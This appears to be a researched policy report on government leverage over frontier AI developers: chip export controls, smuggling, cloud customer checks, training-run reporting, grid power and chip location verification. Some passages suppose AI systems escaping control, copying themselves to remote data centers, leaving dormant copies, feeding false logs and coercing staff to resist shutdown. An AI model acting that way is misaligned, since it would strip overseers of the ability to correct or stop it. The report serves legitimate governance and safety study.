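# Government leverage over frontier AI developers through physical infrastructure

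## What hold do governments have over the physical resources of an AI developer?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Anyone who holds their software can copy it and send it abroad, but making and running it takes specialized chips, large buildings, land and a great deal of electricity, all of which fall under some government's jurisdiction. A government that wants to slow, inspect or stop a developer can therefore refuse an export license for chips, withhold a building permit, tell a utility to disconnect a site or, at the extreme, seize the site.

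Some governments already use such powers to keep advanced chips from rivals. Other writers focus on their use in emergencies. Barnett and Scher (2025) argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that states should build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development on demand. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that thinks advanced AI will probably end in catastrophe on its present course. Readers who reject that forecast may still want to know whether a government could stop a dangerous project if it had to.

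### What a developer runs on, and who owns it

The basic resource is compute, which means both computing power and the chips that supply it. AI chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Analysts count them in "H100 equivalents", after a widely used Nvidia chip. Each server holds several chips, and fast cables link racks of servers so that thousands of chips can work on one job.

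*Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) describes the data center around those racks. Electricity arrives from the public grid at high voltage, and large sites have a substation to lower the voltage. The computers use between 70 and 90 percent of the electricity, and much of the rest powers cooling by air or water. If the grid fails, batteries supply power for the first minutes until diesel generators take over. Fiber-optic lines connect the site to the internet. In 2023 a typical new data center had a capacity of about 20 megawatts, enough for some 16,000 H100s, and only one or two hundred sites in the world exceeded 100 megawatts. OpenAI alone was using about 1,900 megawatts by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

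OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory are better placed because their parent companies own very large numbers of chips, though the laboratories share them with other users. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

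The building may belong to yet another firm. In a "colocation" data center, a specialist company owns the power supply, cooling and security, and rents space to the computers' owners. Counting the utility and the network carriers, a single model may depend on half a dozen companies, and a government might approach any of them if the developer will not or cannot act. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) lists the options in order, from the developer through the cloud provider, the data center operator and the network firms to the electricity grid. The options become less precise along the way, because a developer can switch off one model but a utility can only cut off a whole site, including everyone else's computers in it.

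### Training and serving

Developers use compute to train models and to serve them. In training, a large cluster of chips processes an enormous body of data and adjusts, step by step, the numbers that determine the model's output. These numbers, called the model weights, are then saved in a file. Serving, or inference, means loading that file onto chips and running the model to answer questions or carry out tasks.

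Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, while running one copy takes only a few. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) more cautiously suggested that a copy might need a few dozen chips, which is still no more than a handful of servers. The weights of the leading open models, which anyone can download, take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive.

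Running one copy of a model takes little compute, but serving many users takes a lot. Around a billion people use OpenAI's products, and Epoch AI estimates that serving them took about half of the company's compute in 2025, with research and training taking the other half. Stopping a training run requires officials to find only one or a few very large sites, but stopping a finished model requires them to find every copy. Colgan and colleagues observe that the sites that could run a model are smaller, more numerous and harder to see than the sites that could have produced it. But a single copy on a few servers can do only so much work at once. A system running in thousands of copies would still need a lot of hardware, which is easier to find.

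### Four features of compute, and which of them have weakened

In 2024, Sastry and colleagues, nineteen researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, set out the standard argument for governing AI through its hardware. They compared compute with the other ingredients of AI (data, algorithms and skilled people) and found that compute has four features the others lack or have to a lesser degree.

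Compute is detectable because a large cluster needs a building the size of several football fields, heavy cooling and as much power as tens of thousands of homes. It is also excludable, since whoever possesses a chip can keep others from using it, for example by unplugging its network cable or power cord. Algorithms can't be withheld this way once they are public. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Compute is quantifiable because officials can count chips and measure how many operations each performs per second. Its supply chain is also concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC depended on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML builds, and Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data center GPU design.

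Of these features, the supply chain has changed least in nearly three years, and Barnett still calls it extremely concentrated. Excludability also survives, in the sense that whoever possesses a chip can unplug it as easily as before. But a government can do this only through a company that it can find and compel, and Barnett warns that smuggling and ordinary sales are spreading chips to more owners in more countries.

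Quantifiability has weakened most. Chips can still be counted as well as before, but training compute has become an unreliable measure of how capable, and so how dangerous, a model is. Laws rely on that measure. The EU's AI Act attaches safety duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. But better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of capability, by between threefold and sixtyfold per year in the estimates Barnett collects. At the low end, a model that once took 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take 10<sup>25</sup> about two years later, and at the high end after seven months.

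Developers have other ways to get more capability from less training. They can let a finished model work longer on each problem, or train a small model on the output of a large one. Adapting an existing model typically takes less than one percent of the compute used to train it originally, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). *Beyond Training* (2026) calls the idea that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier", and would keep compute thresholds only as a first screen. That conclusion does not require so strong a claim, because a threshold would fail once some models below it were dangerous, even if more compute still produced better models on average.

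Data centers have also become harder to detect, but only small ones. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) argues that nobody can hide a frontier-scale data center. But a developer could split a training run among many sites, each too small for any proposed registration requirement, and have them exchange updates over ordinary internet connections. In Rahman's simulations, this costs about three times as much as training in one place at the scale of the EU threshold, and the extra cost grows steeply for larger runs. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) leaves open whether distributed training can keep up with the large companies' own clusters, and names the "no off-switch" problem as one of the method's dangers.

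Even a small site can sometimes be detected. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that a site with 16 H100s draws about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as some 20 American households. If the site had its own meter, it would stand out to anyone who checked the grid's load data. If it shared a factory's meter, inspectors would have to visit to find it. Satellites readily pick out facilities above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 6,000 H100s on Parshall's figures. A secret attempt to train a frontier model in one place would therefore be conspicuous, but a stolen copy running on a few servers might well go unnoticed.

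### Slow powers and fast powers

Some government powers are slow because they only limit what a developer can add, such as new chips, sites and grid connections. The usual example is an export control, a rule that makes it illegal to send listed goods or technology to certain places or people without a license. It can keep next year's chips from a developer, but the chips already installed keep working. Fast powers stop what is already running. One example is a shutdown order, a binding government instruction to switch off a model, a data center or its power supply.

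OpenAI's growth illustrates the difference. Epoch AI estimates that the company had the equivalent of 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024 and about 1.7 million a year later. If a government had completely cut off its supply at the start of 2025, OpenAI would have ended the year with less than a quarter of the compute it actually had. That would have been a severe loss for a firm racing its competitors, but it would still have had ample hardware to serve its existing models and, by Barnett's figures, enough to train another.

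These powers are sorted by their effect, and a single statute can supply both kinds. Export controls normally work slowly, but they worked fast on June 12, 2026, when a Commerce Department directive led Anthropic to take its two most powerful models offline. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, has since described this use of export controls as improvisation with a "blunt trade instrument".

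### Two kinds of runaway project

A runaway project is one that advances beyond outside control. This can happen in two ways, which create nearly opposite problems for a government.

In one case, the developer's system has escaped and the developer wants it stopped as much as anyone does. The developer will carry out a shutdown order at once, if it has not already acted. Researchers call such an escape loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organization RAND, defines the term as a situation where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) notes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report uses a stricter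 definition, under which the system must be outside anyone's control and regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. When the developer is willing, legal force adds little at the company's own sites. The difficulty is stopping copies that run on machines the developer does not control and perhaps cannot locate.

In the other case, the developer is unwilling and contests, delays or defies the order. The company may have full control of its system even though the government does not, so the RAND definition need not apply. Officials probably know where the main data centers are, but they need a legal power that survives a challenge and someone other than the developer who can carry out the order.

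Real cases may be harder to classify. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented space. The resulting agent breaks into hundreds of organizations and feeds the firm false logs. The original developer would gladly help but has no control over the adapted agent or its hardware. The firm has that control but sees nothing wrong, so it might resist an order in good faith. A capable system might even persuade or coerce a willing company's staff into refusing.

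### Five steps from warning to shutdown

Each of these powers works only if all five steps succeed: detect, decide, order, carry out and verify.

Detecting means learning that something has gone wrong and which machines are involved. For now, the main source of warnings is developers' own tests and monitoring. Deciding means that someone with authority concludes that the danger justifies the damage a shutdown would do. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should set off an emergency response, so officials would have to argue about the standard and the evidence at the same time. The order then needs a legal basis and must go to the right party, which can be hard to identify when one company trains the model, another owns the chips and a third owns the building.

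To carry out the order, someone has to stop the software, disconnect the network or open the circuit breakers. On-site power (batteries, generators or gas turbines at the data center) can keep the machines running after a utility cuts the line. Officials then have to verify that the system has stopped and that no copy is running elsewhere. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of model weights an unsolved problem, partly because ordinary training leaves many copies on many chips. Gruetzemacher adds that a hostile system might leave dormant copies behind, so a government that restored power too soon would face the same threat again.

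Frameworks for emergency response divide the work slightly differently. Gruetzemacher's sequence also has a verification step, but it comes straight after detection and means checking that the alarm is genuine. In the five steps above, that check is part of deciding, and verifying means checking the result.

The main powers, current and proposed, differ in speed and in who holds them:

| Power | Slow or fast | Who holds it |
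|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | Slow | US Commerce Department |
| Know-your-customer rules, which make cloud providers check and record who rents their computers | Slow; they mainly supply information for the other powers | Governments set the rules; cloud providers do the checking |
| Permits for land, construction and grid connections | Slow | Local, state and national authorities; utilities |
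| Cutting off grid electricity | Fast | Utilities, grid operators and the governments that can direct them |
| Emergency orders and seizure | Fast | US president, within limits set by Congress and the courts |
| Export-control orders aimed at a finished model | Fast | US Commerce Department |
| Proposed shutdown laws | Fast | US authorities, if legislators pass them |
| Powers of the EU, the UK and China | Both | Each government, over companies and sites within its reach |
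| Joint shutdown across borders | Fast | No single holder; each state acts on its own territory |

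## How far do chip export controls reach?

The United States has more power over the sale of advanced AI chips than any other government, even though factories in Taiwan make most of them. It exercises that power through export law. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers that law and can change its rules within days. But export law mostly covers goods going to a foreign country or a foreign company, so it restricts a Chinese developer, or a data center in Malaysia, far more than an American developer buying chips for a site in Texas.

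### How a chip comes to need a license

BIS's main legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military uses. Congress left the details to regulations, which a company must work through in order before it ships chips.

Chip export controls start with the Commerce Control List, which assigns a code to each type of controlled item. Advanced AI chips have the code 3A090, and computers that contain them have 4A090. Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends largely on its "total processing performance", which is roughly how many trillion operations it performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. BIS set the main threshold at 4,800 in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores nearly 16,000.

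The company then checks the destination and the buyer. BIS sorts countries into groups, and Group D:5 contains those under a US arms embargo, including China. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a license to ship advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the chips are going to Singapore. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement still applied, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026).

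If the sale needs a license, officials review the application under a policy BIS has announced in advance. A "presumption of denial" means applicants should expect a refusal, while "case-by-case" review leaves the outcome open. BIS can also use a private "is-informed" letter to tell one company that a particular transaction now needs a license. It has done so fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes.

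The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to some goods made abroad. Without it, the controls would achieve little, because a chip can go straight from a Taiwanese factory to a Malaysian data center. The rule covers foreign-made goods that are the direct product of certain US technology or software, or that come from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. TSMC relies on American design software and machines, so its advanced AI chips fall under the rule. For these chips the rule applies to destinations worldwide, and BIS kept that scope when it revised its regulations in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

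Export law also applies to some activity inside the United States, through "deemed exports". If an American firm releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in California who is not a permanent resident, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. The rule covers know-how and code, so letting a foreign engineer work on a rack of chips in Texas does not count as exporting the chips. The June 2026 order to Anthropic went much further than usual, because it covered access to finished models by any foreign national, including those living in the United States.

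### From the 2022 controls to the rules now in force

BIS introduced the first broad controls on October 7, 2022, covering advanced chips, computers that contain them and equipment for making them. A year later it extended the controls to more chips and more countries, and added a test based on where a buyer is headquartered.

The most ambitious version was the AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with countries sorted into tiers, and placed controls on some model weights. Exporters had until May 15 to comply with most of it, but that month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded it on November 19, 2026, and removed the control-list entry for model weights. A French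 or Japanese developer can therefore still buy chips for a site at home without a US license, which the rule could have required.

The rule that replaced it, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect three days after BIS filed it. It restores the older license requirements for countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. In those five countries, companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The rule also restricts large-scale renting of overseas compute to Chinese companies. It gives chip factories fewer ways to show that an advanced chip designed by a customer in a restricted country is not a controlled AI chip. A Chinese developer therefore faces controls on buying foreign chips, renting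 them and having its own designs made abroad.

### Sales to China and the Gulf

The US loosened its controls on chip sales to China before tightening them. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200 chip, which is of the same generation as the H100 but has more memory. A month later, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved such sales from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Between December and May, companies asked to ship over 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS approved 879,000, about a quarter. These figures come from a House committee, as reported in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

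Few of the approved chips reached China, partly because Beijing requires its own import licenses. In July a Commerce official told Congress that there had been "very few" shipments, and Reuters later reported that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's US license was understood to allow up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the third quarter and has since stopped shipping them. Washington can gain little by withholding chips that Beijing is already keeping out to help Chinese chipmakers.

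Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain off limits to China. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) predicts that Congress is likely to write that restriction into law by the end of 2026 and keep it in place for at least 18 months. McGuire, a former US official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, also expects Congress to pass a second bill banning sales of ASML's immersion lithography machines to China. That ban would take longer to have an effect because it would limit the factories that would make future chips.

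The Gulf states want American chips badly, which gives Washington more leverage there. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are in Group D:4, so their purchases need licenses. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. The exemption for American companies covers only the five newly added countries. An American cloud provider therefore needs BIS's permission to equip a data center in Abu Dhabi, whereas in Malaysia the exporter would only have to file a report.

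### Why the controls hardly touch an American site

Moving servers from a warehouse in Texas to a data center in Texas is not an export, so the seller needs no license, even if the buyer is Chinese. McGuire gives the example of Aivres, the American affiliate of the Chinese server maker Inspur. Inspur is on the Entity List, the US government's register of foreign organizations that need special permission to buy American technology, but suppliers can still sell AI chips to Aivres in the United States without a license.

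Other laws might stop a domestic delivery, though Congress wrote none of them for this purpose:

- The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president prioritize contracts and allocate goods for national defense. The president could order chip sellers to serve other customers first.
- Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. This could reduce the supply of chips from Taiwan. But the Commerce Department must investigate first, which can take up to 270 days, and import limits normally apply to a type of product and not to one customer.
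- The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block transactions in which a foreign party has an interest, after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad. An American company's runaway project would fit that description poorly.

Taiwan could also refuse to let the chips leave, but its government depends on American protection and would be very unlikely to do so unless Washington asked it to.

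Any of these measures would also have to name the right company. An order to stop deliveries to OpenAI, for example, would miss the chips it leases from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, but extending the order to those firms' purchases would hurt their other customers.

### Smuggling and shell companies

Many chips get past the controls even where they apply. In *Diversion and resale* (2026), Juniewicz estimates for Epoch AI that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the compute in the country. The low end has the firmest support, since indictments and investigative reporting alone point to nearly 300,000. Estimates above that include an allowance for undetected smuggling, which depends much more on the model's assumptions.

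Other evidence also suggests a large trade. CNAS (2025), a Washington security think tank, found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, implying a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. It called these data patchy and probably unreliable. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. A sixfold gap is rare, although countries' trade figures often disagree.

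Individual prosecutions account for relatively few chips. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving the export or attempted export of at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, less than 1 percent of Juniewicz's median estimate.

McGuire's account of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, shows how chips can reach a suspect buyer without anyone hiding a shipment. A newly created Singapore owner took over Megaspeed in November 2023, three weeks after BIS extended the controls to Chinese-owned companies worldwide. Megaspeed had no customers, had never run a data center, and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a commitment from Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips, which suppliers shipped without a license because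 Megaspeed was Singaporean on paper. Nvidia reportedly put the company on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other firms that had bought Nvidia's chips kept supplying it. On December 3, 2026, Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia throughout this period, told a Senate committee that he had not known Megaspeed was diverting chips. Investigators have not yet established how many went to China.

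The controls leak badly, but they have probably still held China back. If Juniewicz's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100 equivalents is a third of the country's compute, the total is about 2 million, not much more than the 1.7 million OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. Some of China's shortfall reflects Beijing's own import limits and the smaller budgets of Chinese companies. Even a modest leak matters, though, to a government trying to contain one dangerous project, because a sixth of that many smuggled chips would make a cluster equivalent to over 100,000 H100s, as large as any Barnett thinks a frontier training run needs.

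### What a complete cutoff would cost a developer

If a government overcame all these obstacles and stopped every new chip from reaching a developer, the size of the setback would depend on how fast the developer's computing power had been growing. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was doubling every nine months. When sales grow steadily for long enough, the total stock grows at the same rate, so nine months is a reasonable estimate of the doubling time for a typical large buyer's computing power.

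A developer that starts with a stock S would then expect to have S × 2<sup>t/9</sup> after t months. With a cutoff, it still has S. The shortfall, as a share of the expected stock, is 1 − 2<sup>−t/9</sup>.

OpenAI has grown faster than this. The power capacity of its computing tripled during 2024, from 0.2 to 0.6 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. During 2025 its stock of chips, in H100 equivalents, more than quadrupled, which works out at a doubling every 5.6 months. The table starts from 1.7 million H100 equivalents and gives the shortfall at both rates:

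| Time since cutoff | Stock with the cutoff | Planned stock, doubling every 9 months | Shortfall | Shortfall if doubling every 5.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.7 million | 1.84 million | 7% | 12% |
| 6 months | 1.7 million | 2.70 million | 37% | 52% |
| 12 months | 1.7 million | 4.28 million | 60% | 77% |

If export controls cut off a developer's supply of new chips, the chips it had already installed would keep running, except for a few that would break down and could not be replaced. After a month the developer would be slightly behind its plans, and it might not be behind at all if it had servers waiting in a warehouse.

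Even when BIS targets chips already abroad, its stated threat is to withhold later ones. Under the November 2026 rule, overseas data centers that were already supplying large amounts of compute to Chinese companies must get a license within 90 days "or face future export restrictions".

The table also overstates the harm to a determined developer, which could get more out of the chips it has. If algorithms improved threefold in a year, the low end of Barnett's range, the same 1.7 million H100 equivalents could by then do work that would have taken 5.1 million at the start. The developer could also stop serving customers. OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve customers in 2025, so moving those chips to research and training would double the compute for that work, making up for nine months of lost growth at the slower rate in the table. The developer would lose most of its revenue,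 which an ordinary company could not bear for long, but a company already defying its government might accept the loss for a few months.

Finally, the developer could rent chips that others already own. Most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues, so there would be plenty to bid for. To enforce a cutoff, officials would have to stop cloud companies from leasing existing chips to the developer or its front companies, which would require knowing who the customers are.

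## Can a government find out who is using large amounts of compute, and where?

A government has to find a project before it can stop it, and the US government has no complete list of who uses large amounts of AI compute in the country, or in which buildings. Export licenses record where a chip first went abroad, but not who rents it a year later. Sales within the United States leave no such record.

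*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, by the American think tank IAPS, separates three facts officials may want to confirm: where a chip is, who has access to it, and what they use it for. A shutdown order requires at least the first two, because officials must know whom to serve it on and where to carry it out.

Two cases are especially hard. In one, an American developer trains a dangerous model in its own data center in Texas. Officials know the address but cannot see what is happening inside. In the other, a stolen model runs on four servers, with 32 H100s in total, that a shell company rents from a reseller in Singapore. Officials may notice the effects, such as a series of cyberattacks, long before they find the machines.

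### Checks on cloud customers

In *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule, like the one banks follow when opening accounts, for American companies that rent out servers, storage and networking over the internet. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024), the rule would mainly require these cloud providers to identify their foreign customers to the department and to report any transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers* notes that foreign resellers would have to check identities too. The department could then restrict or ban access for particular people or countries, according to the National Law Review.

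Comments closed in April 2024, but no final rule followed. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025. The government could revive the identity checks without Congress because they rest on a 2021 order under a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks, which was still in force in March 2026, according to the Federal Register (2026). The reports on training runs came from a 2023 order that President Trump has revoked, so requiring them would probably take a new order.

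BIS has begun to use export law to make data centers check some of their customers. It had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies could therefore rent chips they could not legally buy. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) gives the example of INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 chips.

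To restrict such deals, the November 2026 rule requires sellers to get a license if they know their chips will go to a data center abroad that provides large amounts of compute to companies based in China or another embargoed country. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million points of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s. INF Tech's Blackwells would exceed that several times over. Operators must add together sites they have linked to work as one, and they cannot avoid the rule by switching chips to Chinese customers after delivery. BIS expects "robust due diligence on their customers", including indirect owners (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

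The January 2026 policy on H200 sales to China requires exporters to give BIS lists of intended remote users who are in, or whose ultimate parent is in, any of eight places, including China and Russia, according to Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*.

An American data center can still rent its chips to a Chinese company, because no chip is exported. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS also require a license when a foreign person uses a controlled item remotely over a network, but BIS would still have to decide which chips, countries and users to cover. The House took up the bill on January 12, 2026, according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), and passed it that month. A companion bill was awaiting a Senate vote at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

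In a statement from the Office of Senator McCormick (2025), the bill's sponsors argued that BIS had "no authority to require a license" for remote access. Tan thought BIS could already restrict foreign data centers by attaching conditions to chip exports, and the November rule suggests Tan was right. The bill would now matter mainly for data centers in the United States. A milder proposal, the Cloud Security Act of June 2026, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

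Cloud companies' lawyers stress the compliance burden. Fenwick, in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, compared the 2024 proposal to financial regulation. Crowell & Moring, in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026), warns that the new bill could disrupt compliance systems that cloud companies have built on nearly twenty years of settled practice. Tan adds that BIS already struggles to enforce its hardware controls, and that foreign data centers might turn to Chinese chips to avoid the paperwork, although Chinese suppliers currently have few to spare.

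Monitoring also raises a privacy objection. Cloud providers generally say they do not monitor what their customers run, though they have the technical means to. Tan's proposal would ease both worries by applying strict checks to companies already on the Entity List and auditing other renters only above a compute threshold. This would spare most ordinary customers the burden, but a customer renting 32 chips would also go unaudited.

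Restrictions can also reduce what a government can learn. US surveillance law lets intelligence agencies collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud providers. If a ban pushes Chinese developers onto Chinese chips, the agencies lose that source. Tan leaves open whether the intelligence is worth the risk of letting Chinese developers keep their access.

None of these checks would help with the Texas developer, which is American and doesn't rent from anyone. They might help with the shell company, but probably only after an attack. Tan lists several ways to evade them, including shell companies that hide the real owner, virtual private networks that hide a user's internet address, and splitting work among several clusters. A careful reseller could collect genuine company papers and still not learn who was behind the company. But if investigators traced an attack to one of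 the reseller's servers, they could learn from the reseller's records which customer had rented the machine and how that customer had paid, and the reseller could then disconnect the customer.

### Reports on large training runs

When a developer owns its data center, the government can ask the developer directly what it is doing. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act to require two kinds of report. Companies training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations had to describe their training activities, the security of the model weights and the results of safety tests. Companies that acquired or possessed a cluster capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second (about 50,000 H100 chips at their 8-bit speed) had to report its location and total computing power.

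BIS proposed in September 2024 to make the reports quarterly but had not finished that rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. A month earlier, five senators led by Mitt Romney had introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. The bill used the same two thresholds and would have created an office in the Commerce Department to set up reporting procedures and review models before release. It lapsed two weeks after it was introduced, when that Congress ended. No general federal reporting requirement has replaced the order's.

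California and the EU require some AI developers to report information about their models, but not which data center is running them. California's SB 53 requires large developers above its training-compute threshold to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting its compute threshold, or of learning that it will. They must also document the compute and energy used for training.

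If the Texas developer complied, these laws would at least alert officials to a very large model. But the developer does the calculations itself, and one that was already defying the government might stop reporting. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company spending billions on chips. The four rented servers would not trigger the training thresholds because they run a finished model.

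Employees may know things that a company leaves out of its reports. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical developer whose new model speeds up AI research tenfold. Its safety teams fear that the model will soon be able to copy itself to a remote data center, and some employees who could be useful whistleblowers do not know whom to contact. The paper recommends regular government interviews with staff, a hotline run by specialists, and auditors inside the company, similar to the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. An auditor would probably notice if the Texas site began a large undeclared training run. Auditors would have to be in place before a confrontation, since a company resisting an order could lock them out.

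### Location checks on chips

Engineers can also check where a chip is without visiting it. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes three main approaches: building a satellite-positioning receiver into the chip, exchanging signals with the chip over a network, and "geofencing", which limits how the chip works outside a set area. Network signals are popular for AI chips because modern GPUs can already prove their identity cryptographically, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains.

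In a typical scheme, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its own secret key and sends it back, and the server checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took. No signal can travel faster than light, so if *t* is the round-trip time and *c* is the speed of light, the distance *d* to the chip has an upper limit:

*d* ≤ *c* × *t* / 2

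Light covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Singapore queries a chip and receives a valid reply after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away, because the signal has to travel there and back. The chip could be in Malaysia but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore. The true distance is usually well below the limit, because signals travel about a third slower in optical fiber, cables take detours and network equipment adds delay. Using servers in several cities narrows the area further.

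The operator of a chip can delay its reply but cannot speed it up. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near the server, but a slow one may just be due to a busy network. A disconnected chip sends no reply, and an inspector would have to find out why. A smuggler who managed to extract the chip's secret key could send replies from a computer in Malaysia while the chip worked in Shenzhen.

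The method can still be useful despite these weaknesses. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* found it much less precise than GPS but good enough to help enforce export controls, and estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

The Chip Security Act would require location verification for export-controlled chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced it in the House within a week, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). Exporters would also have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with their chips, as CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains. The bill does not specify a technical method, and Congress has not enacted it.

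A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai objects that such a requirement could let US regulators trace servers at research institutions in Europe and Asia, and perhaps monitor whether the chips were working. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that the software would show only a chip's approximate region and could not reveal data or models. It adds that operators already track more about each chip, including its power use and temperature. This is a good answer to fears of spying on the computation, but it is less likely to satisfy a foreign laboratory that does not want the US government to know where its servers are.

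Supporters concede that smugglers may defeat some checks. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* argues that the checks are still worthwhile if they make smuggling harder, more expensive and easier to detect.

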